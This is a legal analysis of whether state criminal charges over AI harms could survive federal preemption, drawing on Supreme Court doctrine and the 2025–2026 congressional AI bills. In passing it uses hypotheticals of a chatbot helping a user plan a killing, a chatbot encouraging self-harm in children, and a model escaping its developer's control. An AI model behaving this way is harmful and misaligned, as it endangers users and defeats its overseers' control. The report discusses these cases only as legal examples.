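# Whether State Criminal Enforcement Against AI Harms Could Survive Broad Federal Preemption

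## What preemption is and what states can charge

Most criminal law in the United States is state law. State and local prosecutors bring nearly all charges for fraud, assault and homicide, and those offences rarely depend on the tool the offender used. A state can charge a man who defrauds a pensioner by using AI to clone a relative's voice. It can also try to charge a company whose chatbot helped a customer plan a killing. Either defendant may argue that federal law has taken over the subject and left the state no power to prosecute. The strength of that argument depends on the federal statute it relies on. As of December 2026, Congress is debating bills that would override state rules on AI but has enacted none.

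This defence is called preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court said that the clause requires judges to apply valid federal law when it conflicts with state law, but that Congress must find its power to legislate elsewhere in the Constitution. The Court also said that every kind of preemption works the same way. Congress restricts private parties or gives them rights, a state law conflicts with those restrictions or rights, and the federal law prevails.

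### Express, field and conflict preemption

Express preemption is the displacement of state law by explicit wording in a federal statute. When Congress lifted federal controls on airlines in 1978, it also forbade states to enforce any law "relating to rates, routes, or services" of the airlines covered, so that states could not bring back the regulation. A court applying such a clause mostly has to decide how far its words reach, and they can reach state laws that were not aimed at the industry. In a recent case about the weedkiller Roundup, the Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that the federal pesticide statute bars state failure-to-warn claims where the Environmental Protection Agency has approved a label without a cancer warning, as Hjelmaas (2026) reports in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*. The statute prohibits state labelling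 requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones, and according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the Court counted tort suits among them. The clause therefore displaced claims based on a manufacturer's duty to warn its customers, which is about as general as state law gets.

Field preemption occurs when a court infers that federal law leaves no room for state law on a subject. The usual starting point is the Supreme Court's *Rice v. Santa Fe Elevator Corp* (1947). The Rice partnership, a grain dealer, complained to Illinois's commerce commission that certain grain warehouses charged excessive rates, favoured some customers and mixed good public grain with inferior grain of their own. The warehouses held federal licences, and a 1931 amendment had made the Secretary of Agriculture's authority over licence holders "exclusive". For each complaint, the Court asked whether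 the federal act regulated the matter in any way. It did on nine matters, and Illinois lost its power over all of them, even where the federal rule was weaker. For instance, Illinois law let the state fix rates, while the Secretary could only suspend or revoke the licence of a warehouse that overcharged. The act had no rule on three other matters, which concerned approval of contracts and securities issues, so Illinois kept its power over those.

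Conflict preemption displaces a state law when obeying both it and federal law is impossible, or when the state law obstructs Congress's purposes. The Supreme Court's *Florida Lime & Avocado Growers, Inc. v. Paul* (1963) gives the standard illustration of impossibility. California banned the sale of avocados with less than 8 per cent oil, while federal marketing orders judged the ripeness of Florida fruit by picking date, size and weight. If the federal orders had forbidden any avocado with more than 7 per cent oil, no grower could have obeyed both, and California's rule would have fallen without further inquiry. But Florida growers could comply with both by leaving their fruit on the tree a little longer, so the preemption challenge failed, even though California's law carried up to six months in jail.

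The obstruction test comes from the Supreme Court's *Hines v. Davidowitz* (1941). In 1939 Pennsylvania required most adult foreigners to register every year, pay a dollar, and carry a card that any police officer could demand to see, or face a fine or jail. A year later Congress set up a national register that required no card and punished only wilful failure to register. A foreigner could have obeyed both laws. The Court still held that Pennsylvania's law obstructed Congress's purpose, because Congress had sought a middle path and left out several of the burdens that Pennsylvania imposed. The justices relied heavily on the link between the treatment of foreigners and foreign relations, and they distinguished the case from those involving state taxes and food-labelling laws. *Hines* is therefore a doubtful precedent for a company charged over a fraud or a death, but a better one for a company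 that can show that a state prosecution interferes with a national security policy.

The three kinds of preemption overlap, and defendants usually plead more than one. In all three, federal approval of a product does little on its own to decide whether state law survives. California could turn away avocados that carried a federal certificate, but a state jury cannot now demand a further warning on Roundup's federally approved label. The pesticide statute has an express preemption clause, while the farm statute behind the avocado orders had none and set only minimum standards. So a federal safety certificate for an AI model would not by itself shield the developer from state charges, and the wording of the federal statute would matter more. The Supreme Court also said in the avocado case that federal regulation at one end of the stream of commerce does not automatically displace state regulation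 at the other. States could cite that statement if Congress regulated how companies build AI models and wrote nothing about how people sell and use them.

### Savings clauses, exclusive jurisdiction and the presumption

Congress can also set the boundary between federal and state power in the statute itself. A savings clause is a provision in a federal statute that preserves certain state laws or powers. A grant of exclusive jurisdiction gives authority over a subject to one federal agency or to the federal courts alone. The warehouse statute had first a savings clause and then a grant of exclusive jurisdiction. The 1916 version provided that nothing in it should limit state warehouse laws, and under that text a federal court let Alabama go on licensing and inspecting warehouses that already held federal licences. In 1931 Congress removed the savings clause and added the word "exclusive",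 and the Supreme Court based its decision in *Rice* on that change. Justice Frankfurter, in dissent, read "exclusive" more narrowly and would have left the states every power they could reconcile with the Secretary's licensing power.

A savings clause, which preserves state authority, may protect less than a quick reading suggests. In May 2026, Judge Michael Liburdi of the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona barred state officials from enforcing Arizona's gambling laws against event contracts on federally regulated exchanges (*KalshiEX LLC v. Johnson*). These contracts pay out according to whether something happens, such as a team winning. Arizona had already filed twenty criminal counts against Kalshi, which runs such an exchange. Federal law gives the Commodity Futures Trading Commission exclusive jurisdiction over this trading, and the same provision preserves state authority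 "except as hereinabove provided". Judge Liburdi read that exception literally, so states keep only the authority that the exclusive grant has not already removed. When he ruled, courts elsewhere had split over the same prosecutions and threats of prosecution.

Where the text of a federal law is ambiguous, courts apply the presumption against preemption. Under this presumption, which the Supreme Court stated in *Rice*, they assume that Congress did not mean to displace the historic police powers of the states unless that was its "clear and manifest purpose". Punishing crime is the clearest example of those powers. In *Florida Lime & Avocado Growers v. Paul*, the Court applied the presumption to laws against deception and refused to rank them below laws that keep unsafe food off the shelves. A state prosecuting an AI-assisted fraud would rely on both its power to punish crime and its power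 to prevent deception.

Courts drop the presumption against preemption in two situations, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona found both. The first, from *United States v. Locke* (2000), is when a state regulates in an area with a long history of significant federal presence. The second, from *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016), is when Congress has put preemptive language in the statute, which judges then read without favoring the state. *Franklin* concerned an ordinary express preemption clause. Judge Liburdi applied its rule to the phrase "exclusive jurisdiction", which does not mention state law, and that is a larger step than his order makes it look.

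Much then depends on how a court defines the subject being regulated. Arizona said it was regulating gambling, which states have long done. The judge said the subject was trading in swaps, a type of derivative, on federally registered exchanges, and federal statutes on derivatives go back a century. In an AI prosecution, the prosecutor will likewise say that the case is about fraud or homicide, and the defendant will say that it is about AI systems. The prosecutor has the stronger historical argument even if the court accepts the defendant's definition, because Congress has no long record of regulating AI. Once Congress enacts an express preemption clause, however, the defendant has the stronger textual argument.

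### What Congress may not do

*Murphy* limits the form such a clause can take. A federal statute forbade states to authorise sports betting, and New Jersey wanted to allow it at casinos and racetracks. The sports leagues and the federal government defended the ban as a preemption provision. The Supreme Court held that, to preempt state law, a provision must rest on a power that the Constitution gives Congress and must regulate private parties. The betting provision failed the second condition. Someone who opened a betting business, with or without a state's permission, would not have violated it, and it gave nobody a federal right to take bets. It only instructed state legislatures, which violates the anticommandeering rule that Congress may not issue orders directly to state governments. The Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Bets Against Commandeering* likewise states that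 Congress may displace state law in the course of regulating private actors, but not by commanding the states.

A clause beginning "no state may enforce any law regulating AI" looks like such a command. The airline clause does too, but the Court looked past its phrasing to its effect, which was to give airlines a right to operate subject only to federal constraints. The states' best argument would be against a bare moratorium that blocked state AI law without putting a federal rule for private parties in its place. Defenders of the moratorium could reply that the airline statute was itself a deregulation law, and the freedom it gave private companies was enough. That reply seems stronger, at least where the clause identifies the people or businesses it protects.

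Under the same doctrine, Congress cannot make state officers enforce a federal programme. *Printz v. United States* (1997) struck down a federal requirement that local police run background checks on handgun buyers. Congress could preempt a state AI charge, but it could not order a district attorney to bring a charge under a federal AI law.

### Defendants and offences

A state can charge three kinds of defendant over an AI harm. The user is the person who operates the system. The deployer is the business that puts it into service for others, such as a clinic that offers patients a chatbot. The developer is the company that builds and trains the underlying model. One firm may be both developer and deployer, and the charge can then depend on which role the prosecutor targets.

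The preemption defence generally grows stronger from user to deployer to developer. A user who deceives a pensioner with a cloned voice has lied for money, and a federal scheme for AI systems would have little to do with that. A charge against a developer is more likely to concern how the company trained, tested or released its model, which a federal AI regulator would oversee. A deployer charged with lying to customers about its product is in a similar position to the user, while one charged with running an unsafe product is closer to the developer.

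The other distinction is between generally applicable and AI-specific offences. A generally applicable law, such as a fraud or homicide statute, does not single out AI. An AI-specific law applies only to AI systems, their makers or their outputs. An example is a statute that makes it a crime to release a model above a certain size without a safety test. The exact boundary is disputed. Suppose a state charges a developer with manslaughter, on the theory that a careful company would have trained its model to refuse certain requests. The statute is general, but a conviction would in effect set a standard for model design. Roundup's maker won with a similar argument against a general duty to warn.

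Criminal charges also differ from the civil suits that state attorneys general bring against companies. In a civil suit, the state typically alleges a breach of consumer protection law and seeks money penalties or a court order. It need only show that its claims are more likely true than not. A criminal charge, which often comes from a local district attorney, requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and a conviction can send a person to prison.

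Preemption doctrine generally gives little weight to whether a state enforces a rule through criminal or civil law. California could enforce its avocado rule by seizing the fruit, suing for a civil penalty or prosecuting the seller, and the Supreme Court applied the same preemption test to the rule regardless of the remedy. Pennsylvania's jail terms did not protect its registration law from preemption, and the Arizona injunction covers both criminal and civil enforcement. The distinction matters mainly when Congress writes it into a statute, for example by banning state AI laws but exempting provisions that carry criminal penalties.

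### After the preemption defence

A state that defeats the preemption defence must still prove its case. Most serious offences require a guilty state of mind. To convict a company, prosecutors must show that the people who ran it had one, because the law does not treat a model as a person who can intend anything. A defence lawyer will also argue that the user's own decision to kill or steal broke the chain of causation between the model's output and the harm. Free-speech objections are likely too, because much of what these systems produce is text, although the First Amendment does not protect fraud. Other constitutional limits apply. After the avocado law survived the preemption challenge, the Supreme Court sent the case back for a new trial on whether the law unreasonably burdened trade between states.

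Judging whether a particular charge would survive involves four questions, in order. The first is how the federal clause is worded, and the bills now before Congress offer several versions. The second is what the state offence punishes, which was the issue in *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), where the Supreme Court let Kansas prosecute identity theft alongside the federal immigration scheme. The third is how courts have ruled in older fields, including derivatives, securities, banking, pensions and campaign finance, on clauses like the ones Congress might write for AI. The fourth is which court decides, and whether it can halt a prosecution before trial.

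## Reading the clause: what the federal AI proposals would displace

Since May 2025, members of Congress have published a series of proposals that would override state AI rules. All of them would leave a state free to prosecute someone who uses AI to commit an ordinary fraud. They differ on whether a state could enforce a crime written specifically for AI, or charge a developer with a general offence, such as manslaughter, over the way it built its model. The outcome usually depends on a few words, chiefly the phrase that links the preempted state law to AI and the exceptions that follow.

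### The 2025 moratorium and its criminal exception

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending bill with a moratorium that would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Hung (2026) asks what would have happened to a local ordinance in Portland. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, tried to strike the moratorium before the House voted, but the Rules Committee defeated her attempt, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*.

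Two exceptions mattered to prosecutors. States could still enforce requirements under generally applicable laws, provided those laws treated AI the same way as other systems with comparable functions. They could also enforce any provision to the extent that violating it carried a criminal penalty.

The criminal exception covered AI-specific crimes as well as general ones. A state could have made it a crime to release a model without a safety test and enforced that law, even though the moratorium would have blocked a civil fine for the same act. Legislators who wanted to preserve an AI rule would therefore have had a reason to attach a criminal penalty to it. The federal pension statute, by contrast, exempts only generally applicable criminal laws. Judges might have rejected an obvious attempt to evade the moratorium, such as adding a token misdemeanour to a detailed licensing scheme, but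 the House wording gave them little basis for doing so.

The Senate's version dropped the criminal exception and tied the moratorium to federal broadband money, so that it would bind only states that took the money. The Center for American Progress (2025), a progressive think tank, understood either version to block most AI laws in any state it applied to. Under the Senate text, criminal laws written for AI would have had no more protection than civil ones, and prosecutors would have had to rely on general offences such as fraud and homicide. Defendants might also have found the Senate's ban harder to use, because a state that breaks a funding condition usually loses the money, and a defendant cannot always use that breach as a defence.

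Senators Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Ted Cruz of Texas then negotiated a five-year version. It let states keep some general laws, including those on deception, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's voice or likeness, as long as the laws put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn soon abandoned the deal. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) recounts that she forced a vote on removing the moratorium, and the Senate removed it 99 to 1.

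In November 2025, Republican lawmakers were again circulating language to stop states from enforcing AI laws, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). That month, 36 state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress to oppose a federal ban, the law firm McGuireWoods reported in *The Great American AI Act* (2026). Congress did not enact one.

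### Why the executive order cannot preempt state law

President Trump declared in the same month that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI, and in December 2025 he signed an executive order on a national AI policy framework. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argues that preempting state AI laws will still take a bipartisan compromise in Congress. The Supremacy Clause gives priority to the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties. An executive order instructs federal officials, and it can bind private parties or set aside state law only where a statute or the Constitution gives the President that power. No statute lets him cancel state AI laws, so a defendant in a state court today cannot plead the December order as a defence.

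Federal action that rests on a statute is different because it can impose duties that conflict with state law. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) recounts how the Commerce Department used export-control powers in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. If a state had then charged Anthropic with cheating the customers it cut off, the company could have argued that it was impossible to obey both governments. A company that joins the White House's voluntary programme for reviewing new models cannot make that argument, because the programme imposes no duty that could conflict with state law.

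The December order could direct federal lawyers and money. According to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* (2026), it told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that the department considered inconsistent with federal policy, and warned that states with "onerous" AI laws could lose some of their remaining broadband funds. Mitchell (2026), in *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations for 3 Years*, reports that the order also told the White House's science and technology office to recommend preemption legislation to Congress.

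The Justice Department set up an AI Litigation Task Force to bring the challenges. Its lawyers still have to show that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal statute or regulation, because the order gives courts no ground for striking anything down. xAI's suit against Colorado illustrates the limits of the strategy. The company, which develops the Grok models, sued in spring 2026 over a state law that required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side and argued that the law violated the Fourteenth Amendment's equal protection guarantee.

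That argument concerned the content of one anti-discrimination law and would not help a person charged with fraud or manslaughter. Colorado has since replaced the law with what Bullock describes as less onerous, more business-friendly requirements, which probably leaves the court little to decide about the original. Meanwhile, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (2026) found in June that states were increasingly regulating AI, six months after Trump had warned them not to.

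### The 2026 texts

In March 2026 the White House published the framework it wanted Congress to enact. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reports that the framework asked for preemption of state laws on AI developer liability and advised against creating a new federal rulemaking agency. If a statute used the word "liability," it could threaten state prosecutions. Lawyers use the word mostly for civil damages, but it also covers criminal convictions, as a developer charged with manslaughter would argue. The texts that members of Congress have since written mostly avoid this problem by naming the subjects that states may not regulate.

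Senator Blackburn's draft bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, would preempt state laws on how developers of the most advanced models manage catastrophic risk, according to Mondaq's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*. It would also "largely" preempt state laws on digital replicas, which are computer-generated copies of a person's voice or likeness. A state crime aimed at voice clones or deepfakes would therefore be at risk. Because the bill would keep generally applicable law, including common law, a prosecutor could still charge voice-clone fraud as theft by deception, which would be the safer charge.

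#### Section 121 of the Great American AI Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, which members circulate for comment before they introduce a bill. Section 121 would void for three years any state or local law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The draft would exempt laws of general applicability, common-law remedies, and laws on activities upon or after deployment, such as distributing or using an AI system, but it has no exception for criminal penalties.

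The broad definition of development covers what a developer does to a model before deployment, including setting training objectives, training and fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) that the line between development and deployment breaks down, because all the core safety work takes place in development. On that view, a state that can regulate only deployment could not require anyone to build a safer chatbot, although it could still impose penalties over a harmful one.

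How far the section reaches depends on the words "specifically regulating", which Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, says no existing preemption statute contains. The phrase is narrower than "relating to" in the airline statute but broader than "expressly regulates" in the federal law on junk email, which displaces a state law only if the law's text names the forbidden subject. Bullock expects courts to consider what a state law does, not just how it is labeled. On that reading, a law would be preempted if in practice it mainly regulates development, or if companies could realistically comply only by changing how they develop models.

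Bullock's main authority is *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). A federal statute kept states from adding rules for slaughterhouses, and California had banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk. The Supreme Court held that the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses" and that federal law preempted it. Otherwise, the justices reasoned, a state could impose any rule on slaughterhouses by framing it as a sales ban. Federal law preempted the ban even though it was in California's penal code and carried up to a year in jail.

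The same reasoning could defeat some AI crimes. A Texas statute prohibits developing an AI system with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material, and Bullock lists it among the laws that section 121 would almost certainly preempt. Making the violation a felony would not save the statute. Texas could still prosecute people who make, share or possess the images, because those offences do not depend on how anyone trained a model. Under the House moratorium of 2025, by contrast, a criminal penalty would have saved the Texas statute from preemption.

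Chatbot laws are harder to classify. Idaho and other states regulate the companies that operate chatbots for children, which on paper is regulation of deployment. Bullock thinks a court might still find some of these laws preempted if companies could comply only through training or fine-tuning. But a company can often change what a chatbot tells users by filtering its outputs or rewriting its standing instructions, without changing the underlying model, and a prosecutor with engineering evidence of this would have a good reply. The definition of development also leaves a gap because it covers only what happens "prior to its deployment". Companies keep retraining models that the public is already using, and the draft does not settle whether an updated model counts as a new one.

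The sponsors read their draft more narrowly. Mollenkamp, in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, reports that Trahan's office listed a California law on training-data summaries and part of another on watermarking as preempted, and described the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized". Mollenkamp points out that the bill makes no such distinction. A court would start from the statutory text, and a list from one sponsor's office would carry little weight against it.

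Another part of the draft would raise penalties under the federal fraud and money-laundering statutes when offenders use AI, and would double some maximum fines to $2 million, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Defendants in state fraud cases might argue that Congress had taken over the subject of AI fraud. The argument is weak because the draft expressly preserves generally applicable state laws, and fraud statutes are the standard example of such laws.

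The House moratorium of 2025 would have barred states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years but left those laws on the books. A prosecutor could perhaps have charged conduct from that period once the ban ended, if the time limit for prosecution had not run out. Section 121, by contrast, would stop a state from continuing such a law "in effect". Conduct during its three-year term would then probably be lawful, and the Constitution forbids states to punish it retroactively.

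#### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks after releasing that draft, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. The House referred it to two committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page. The bill's preemption section covers three subjects: what developers disclose about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how they manage those risks, and reports to government about safety incidents. On these subjects, states could not adopt or enforce any law, regulation, order "or other requirement" that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers. The sponsors aimed to displace closely related state laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. All three states had already passed those laws, so "new" must mean additional to the federal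 duties, regardless of when the state law passed.

Under the bill, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A homicide charge over the death of one chatbot user would fall outside the clause because it would concern neither a risk on that scale nor any of the three subjects. The crimes most exposed to preemption are those that enforce a state's own reporting rules, such as failing to tell state officials that a model had escaped its developer's control. A charge of lying to investors about safety tests under a general law would survive, because the bill exempts generally applicable laws that "do not target" AI developers.

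Unlike section 121, the bill mentions criminal law. The text on the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page lets states keep their power to regulate the use or deployment of AI through consumer protection, civil rights, contract, "criminal, or privacy laws", provided they do not impose substantive obligations on developers over model development, training, evaluation or release. A defence lawyer might cite that proviso against a manslaughter charge that faults a company's training choices. The better reading is that the proviso only limits the exception. The state would lose that exception, but the ban would still apply only if the charge touched disclosure, audits or incident reports.

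Laws that protect minors from harms arising from the use of AI systems have a separate exception with no proviso. A state could apparently make it a crime to offer children a chatbot that encourages self-harm, even if the only way to comply was to retrain the model. This would leave states better off than section 121 would.

State attorneys general could also opt in to enforce the federal rules and sue for civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, though in some cases a federal suit over the same violations would take priority. Local district attorneys would have no role. The bill would make it a federal crime to wilfully violate a Commerce Department emergency order suspending or restricting a dangerous model, with a sentence of up to ten years in prison.

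One provision could affect state charges against people outside the AI companies. It would give licensed auditors immunity from "suit and liability" under federal and state law for claims of loss from a catastrophic risk they had assessed. The exception is a federal civil action for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. An auditor who took a bribe to approve a model might claim this immunity against a state charge. The defence would probably fail, because a criminal charge is brought on behalf of the public and does not seek compensation for a loss. Congress could remove the doubt by adding the word "civil" to the immunity provision.

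#### The Senate talks and the midterms

In September 2026 John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was negotiating another bill with Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) draws on a Reuters report to describe a bill that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The senators had not published the text, so nobody could yet tell which state charges the override would reach. The blocking power would, however, give companies an argument that the House bills mostly avoid. If federal officials had examined a model and let the company release it, the company would argue that a state prosecution over the release obstructed the federal decision. A savings clause for criminal law would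 largely answer that argument.

If the current Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before its term ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The Democrats' victory in the November midterms makes a broad ban less likely. The House Democrats' AI commission had already complained that the Great American AI Act "does not meet the enormity of the moment", as Bullock notes.

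House plans reported in late November would keep state laws that are stronger than the federal standard. Such a clause would make the federal rules a minimum, much as the avocado marketing orders were, and would displace very little criminal law. Defendants could still dispute whether a state crime on a subject the federal rules ignore counts as "stronger" than the federal standard.

### What counts as a generally applicable law

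Every federal proposal published since 2025 exempts generally applicable laws in some form, so most state prosecutions would depend on what that phrase means. Bullock (2025) writes in *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* that experts agree very little about this. Some laws are still easy to classify, such as California's SB 53, which would probably not qualify because it puts new duties specifically on AI companies.

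Tennessee's ELVIS Act is a harder case. It makes reproducing an artist's voice by any technological means a misdemeanour and a ground for a civil suit. Its wording isn't limited to AI, but legislators clearly passed it in 2024 because AI had made voices easy to copy. A judge who looked only at the wording would call the act generally applicable, but one who considered why the legislature passed it might not.

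The opposite difficulty arises when an old law with no connection to AI burdens AI systems more than other technologies. States wrote the offence of practising medicine without a licence for quacks, for example, and it applies to everybody, but a company whose chatbot diagnoses patients could easily become its most frequent defendant. The law's wording and purpose both favour the state, so the company would have to argue that the law's effect is what counts.

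Congress can steer courts towards one approach, but its drafts have differed on which. The "disproportionate burden" wording of the Blackburn–Cruz compromise would have encouraged judges to look at a law's effects, which would have helped the chatbot company. Under the House's 2025 moratorium, the test was whether a law treated AI in the same manner as comparable systems, which the medical offence arguably does. The FRONTIER Act protects general laws that do not "target" AI developers, a word that suggests a test of purpose. The ELVIS Act might still pass that test, because it is aimed at whoever copies a voice, usually a user.

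Whether a federal clause would block a manslaughter charge over a company's training methods depends partly on the noun it uses. Section 121 bans a kind of "law or regulation", and a homicide statute does not become a different kind of law when the defendant is an AI company. The FRONTIER Act also bans any "other requirement", and the Roundup claims failed on the word "requirements". A developer could therefore argue that a conviction would impose a requirement, though only on a matter within the bill's three subjects. A drafter who wanted to protect state prosecutions would omit "requirement".

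Bullock and colleagues found little in earlier decisions to clarify what the phrase means for AI, and Bullock expects years of litigation and conflicting rulings. After *Franklin*, states also could not count on the presumption against preemption to resolve the uncertainty. Prosecutors would therefore do best to charge the oldest and plainest statute that fits the facts.

### Four specimen clauses

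Because bills change often, this report rates state charges against four simplified clauses rather than any one bill. The clauses cover the range of wording that Congress has considered or might consider. They leave out time limits and funding conditions, which affect how long a ban lasts and whom it binds more than which laws it displaces.

| Specimen | What it would provide | Closest real text |
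|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-authority clause | A federal agency has exclusive authority over AI systems, with no savings clause | None |
| Ban on AI-specific laws | States may not regulate AI, except through generally applicable laws | Senate moratorium, 2025 |
| Ban with a criminal exception | The same ban, which also spares state provisions that carry criminal penalties | House moratorium, 2025 |
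| Development-only ban | States may not regulate how companies develop AI models, but may regulate deployment and use | Section 121 of the Great American AI Act draft, 2026 |

The FRONTIER Act is confined to three subjects, so in most respects it would displace less state law than the development-only ban. The exception is incident reporting. A state law that requires companies to report accidents with models already in public use regulates what happens after deployment, so it might well survive a development-only ban, but the FRONTIER Act would displace it.

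No published AI bill contains an exclusive-authority clause, and the White House framework opposed even a new rulemaking agency. The FRONTIER Act calls the Commerce Department's emergency powers over dangerous models "exclusive", but that only stops other federal officials from acting on the same grounds. The Senate talks could still produce an exclusive-authority clause if negotiators gave one agency exclusive power to approve models. Such a clause could threaten a state prosecution without mentioning state law, as Arizona found when it charged Kalshi.

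## How the Supreme Court treats state crimes beside federal schemes

Many acts are both state and federal crimes. State prosecutors can charge someone who robs an interstate shipment, wrecks a railway bridge or sends a ransom note across state lines, and each of these acts also breaks a federal statute. A federal AI law would overlap with state crimes in the same way, and its text might not settle which of them survive. A court would then have to infer what Congress intended, using the Supreme Court's earlier decisions on state crimes that overlap with federal law.

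Those decisions start from a position that favours the states. In the majority opinion in *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), Justice Samuel Alito wrote that mere overlap with federal criminal law "does not even begin to make a case for conflict preemption". The defendant has to identify a federal statute, a treaty or a constitutional provision that the state charge contradicts. A defendant who argues field preemption must also define the field, and the Court rarely finds that Congress has occupied one. Under *California v. Zook* (1949), courts must judge each dispute individually, so the facts of the leading cases matter a good deal.

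### Kansas v. Garcia

The Immigration Reform and Control Act of 1986 made it unlawful to knowingly hire someone who has no permission to work. Every new employee fills in a federal form, the I-9, with a name, address and Social Security number, and attests that he or she may work. Congress allowed the I-9 and "any information contained in" it to be used only to enforce immigration law and prosecute a few listed federal crimes, including identity theft and perjury. A separate provision bars the use of the verification system as a whole for other law enforcement.

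Ramiro Garcia, Donaldo Morales and Guadalupe Ochoa-Lara had no permission to work, and each took a restaurant job using someone else's Social Security number. They wrote the numbers on their I-9s and on their tax-withholding forms, the federal W-4 and the Kansas K-4. *Kansas v. Garcia* (Simms, 2021) recounts that Garcia was discovered after a speeding stop and that his number belonged to a woman in Texas. Morales admitted that he had bought his from someone he met in a park. The woman whose number Ochoa-Lara used told investigators that income she never earned had been reported under it.

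Kansas charged all three with identity theft, which the state defines as using another person's identifying information with intent to defraud in order to receive a benefit. It also charged Morales and Ochoa-Lara with making false information. The state dropped the counts based on the I-9s, relied on the tax forms, and won convictions. The Kansas Supreme Court reversed them, reasoning that because the false numbers also appeared on the I-9s, they were information "contained in" the protected form no matter where else the men had written them.

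The U.S. Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four, though all nine justices rejected the express preemption argument. The 1986 act's clause displacing state penalties covers employers and recruiters and does not mention workers. Alito pointed out that information "contained in" one place can also be in many others. On the Kansas court's reading, once a man put his name on an I-9, his sister could not legally use it to address a birthday card to him.

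The justices split on the field argument. The defendants described the field as fraud on the federal employment verification system. The majority answered that tax forms are not part of that system but exist to collect income tax, and that a false number on them corrupts the records used for disability, unemployment and retirement benefits. The defendants replied that the "benefit" Kansas accused them of seeking was a job, which they could get only by appearing to have permission to work. The majority held that the tax forms had helped the men get jobs but had done nothing to show that they were allowed to work.

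The conflict argument failed as well. Anyone could obey both the federal act and the Kansas statutes, so the defendants had to argue that the state prosecutions obstructed Congress's purposes. They said Congress wanted federal prosecutors alone to decide when to charge unauthorised workers, partly because such workers might cooperate in bigger cases. But Congress had itself made it a crime to put false information on a W-4, so it had clearly not decided to spare people who did so. Alito added that only federal law, not the enforcement preferences of federal officers, can displace state law.

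That last point would help a state that prosecuted an AI company over the Justice Department's objection, because the department would need a statute to block the prosecution. The Court did not have to test the principle in *Garcia*, because federal agents had taken part in all three investigations and the federal government supported Kansas.

Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the four dissenters, accepted that the act had no express bar but thought it reserved a narrow subject for the federal government: fraud committed to show permission to work. Otherwise, he reasoned, a state could make workers submit its own copy of the I-9 on the same day and prosecute lies on that form. At Morales's trial, the state presented testimony that employees needed proof of eligibility to work, and the judge found that Morales had convinced his employer he was "a legal citizen". Breyer would have allowed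 the same charge if Morales had used the number to pay less tax or hide a criminal record. Because new employees nearly always fill in the I-9 and tax-withholding forms together, he thought the majority had opened a "colossal loophole".

The majority better explained what the statutes covered, though Breyer better explained why Morales lied. Because Kansas gave up its I-9 charges, the Court in *Garcia* never decided whether a state may prosecute a lie on the federal form itself. State courts had disagreed about such cases before 2020. A Missouri appeals court let prosecutors charge forgery over a false Social Security number on an employment document. The Iowa Supreme Court barred forgery and identity-theft charges against Martha Martinez, who had given her employer a fictitious driving licence and Social Security card. The Iowa court's broad view of the preempted field looks wrong after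 *Garcia*, but the documents Martinez handed over during hiring were closer to federal verification than a tax form is.

Federal AI bills would also create paperwork, such as incident reports and audit results. If Congress restricted the use of those documents as it restricted the use of the I-9, a prosecutor could still build a fraud case on the company's emails, sales material and contracts, even if they contained the same facts.

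### Sedition, registration and work

Federal law can, however, preempt state crimes without a clause that mentions them. In *Pennsylvania v. Nelson* (1956), a Pennsylvania court had sentenced Steve Nelson, an acknowledged Communist, to twenty years in prison for sedition. The federal Smith Act of 1940 already punished anyone who knowingly advocated the violent overthrow of the government, and a federal court had convicted Nelson too. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the federal act made the state law unenforceable.

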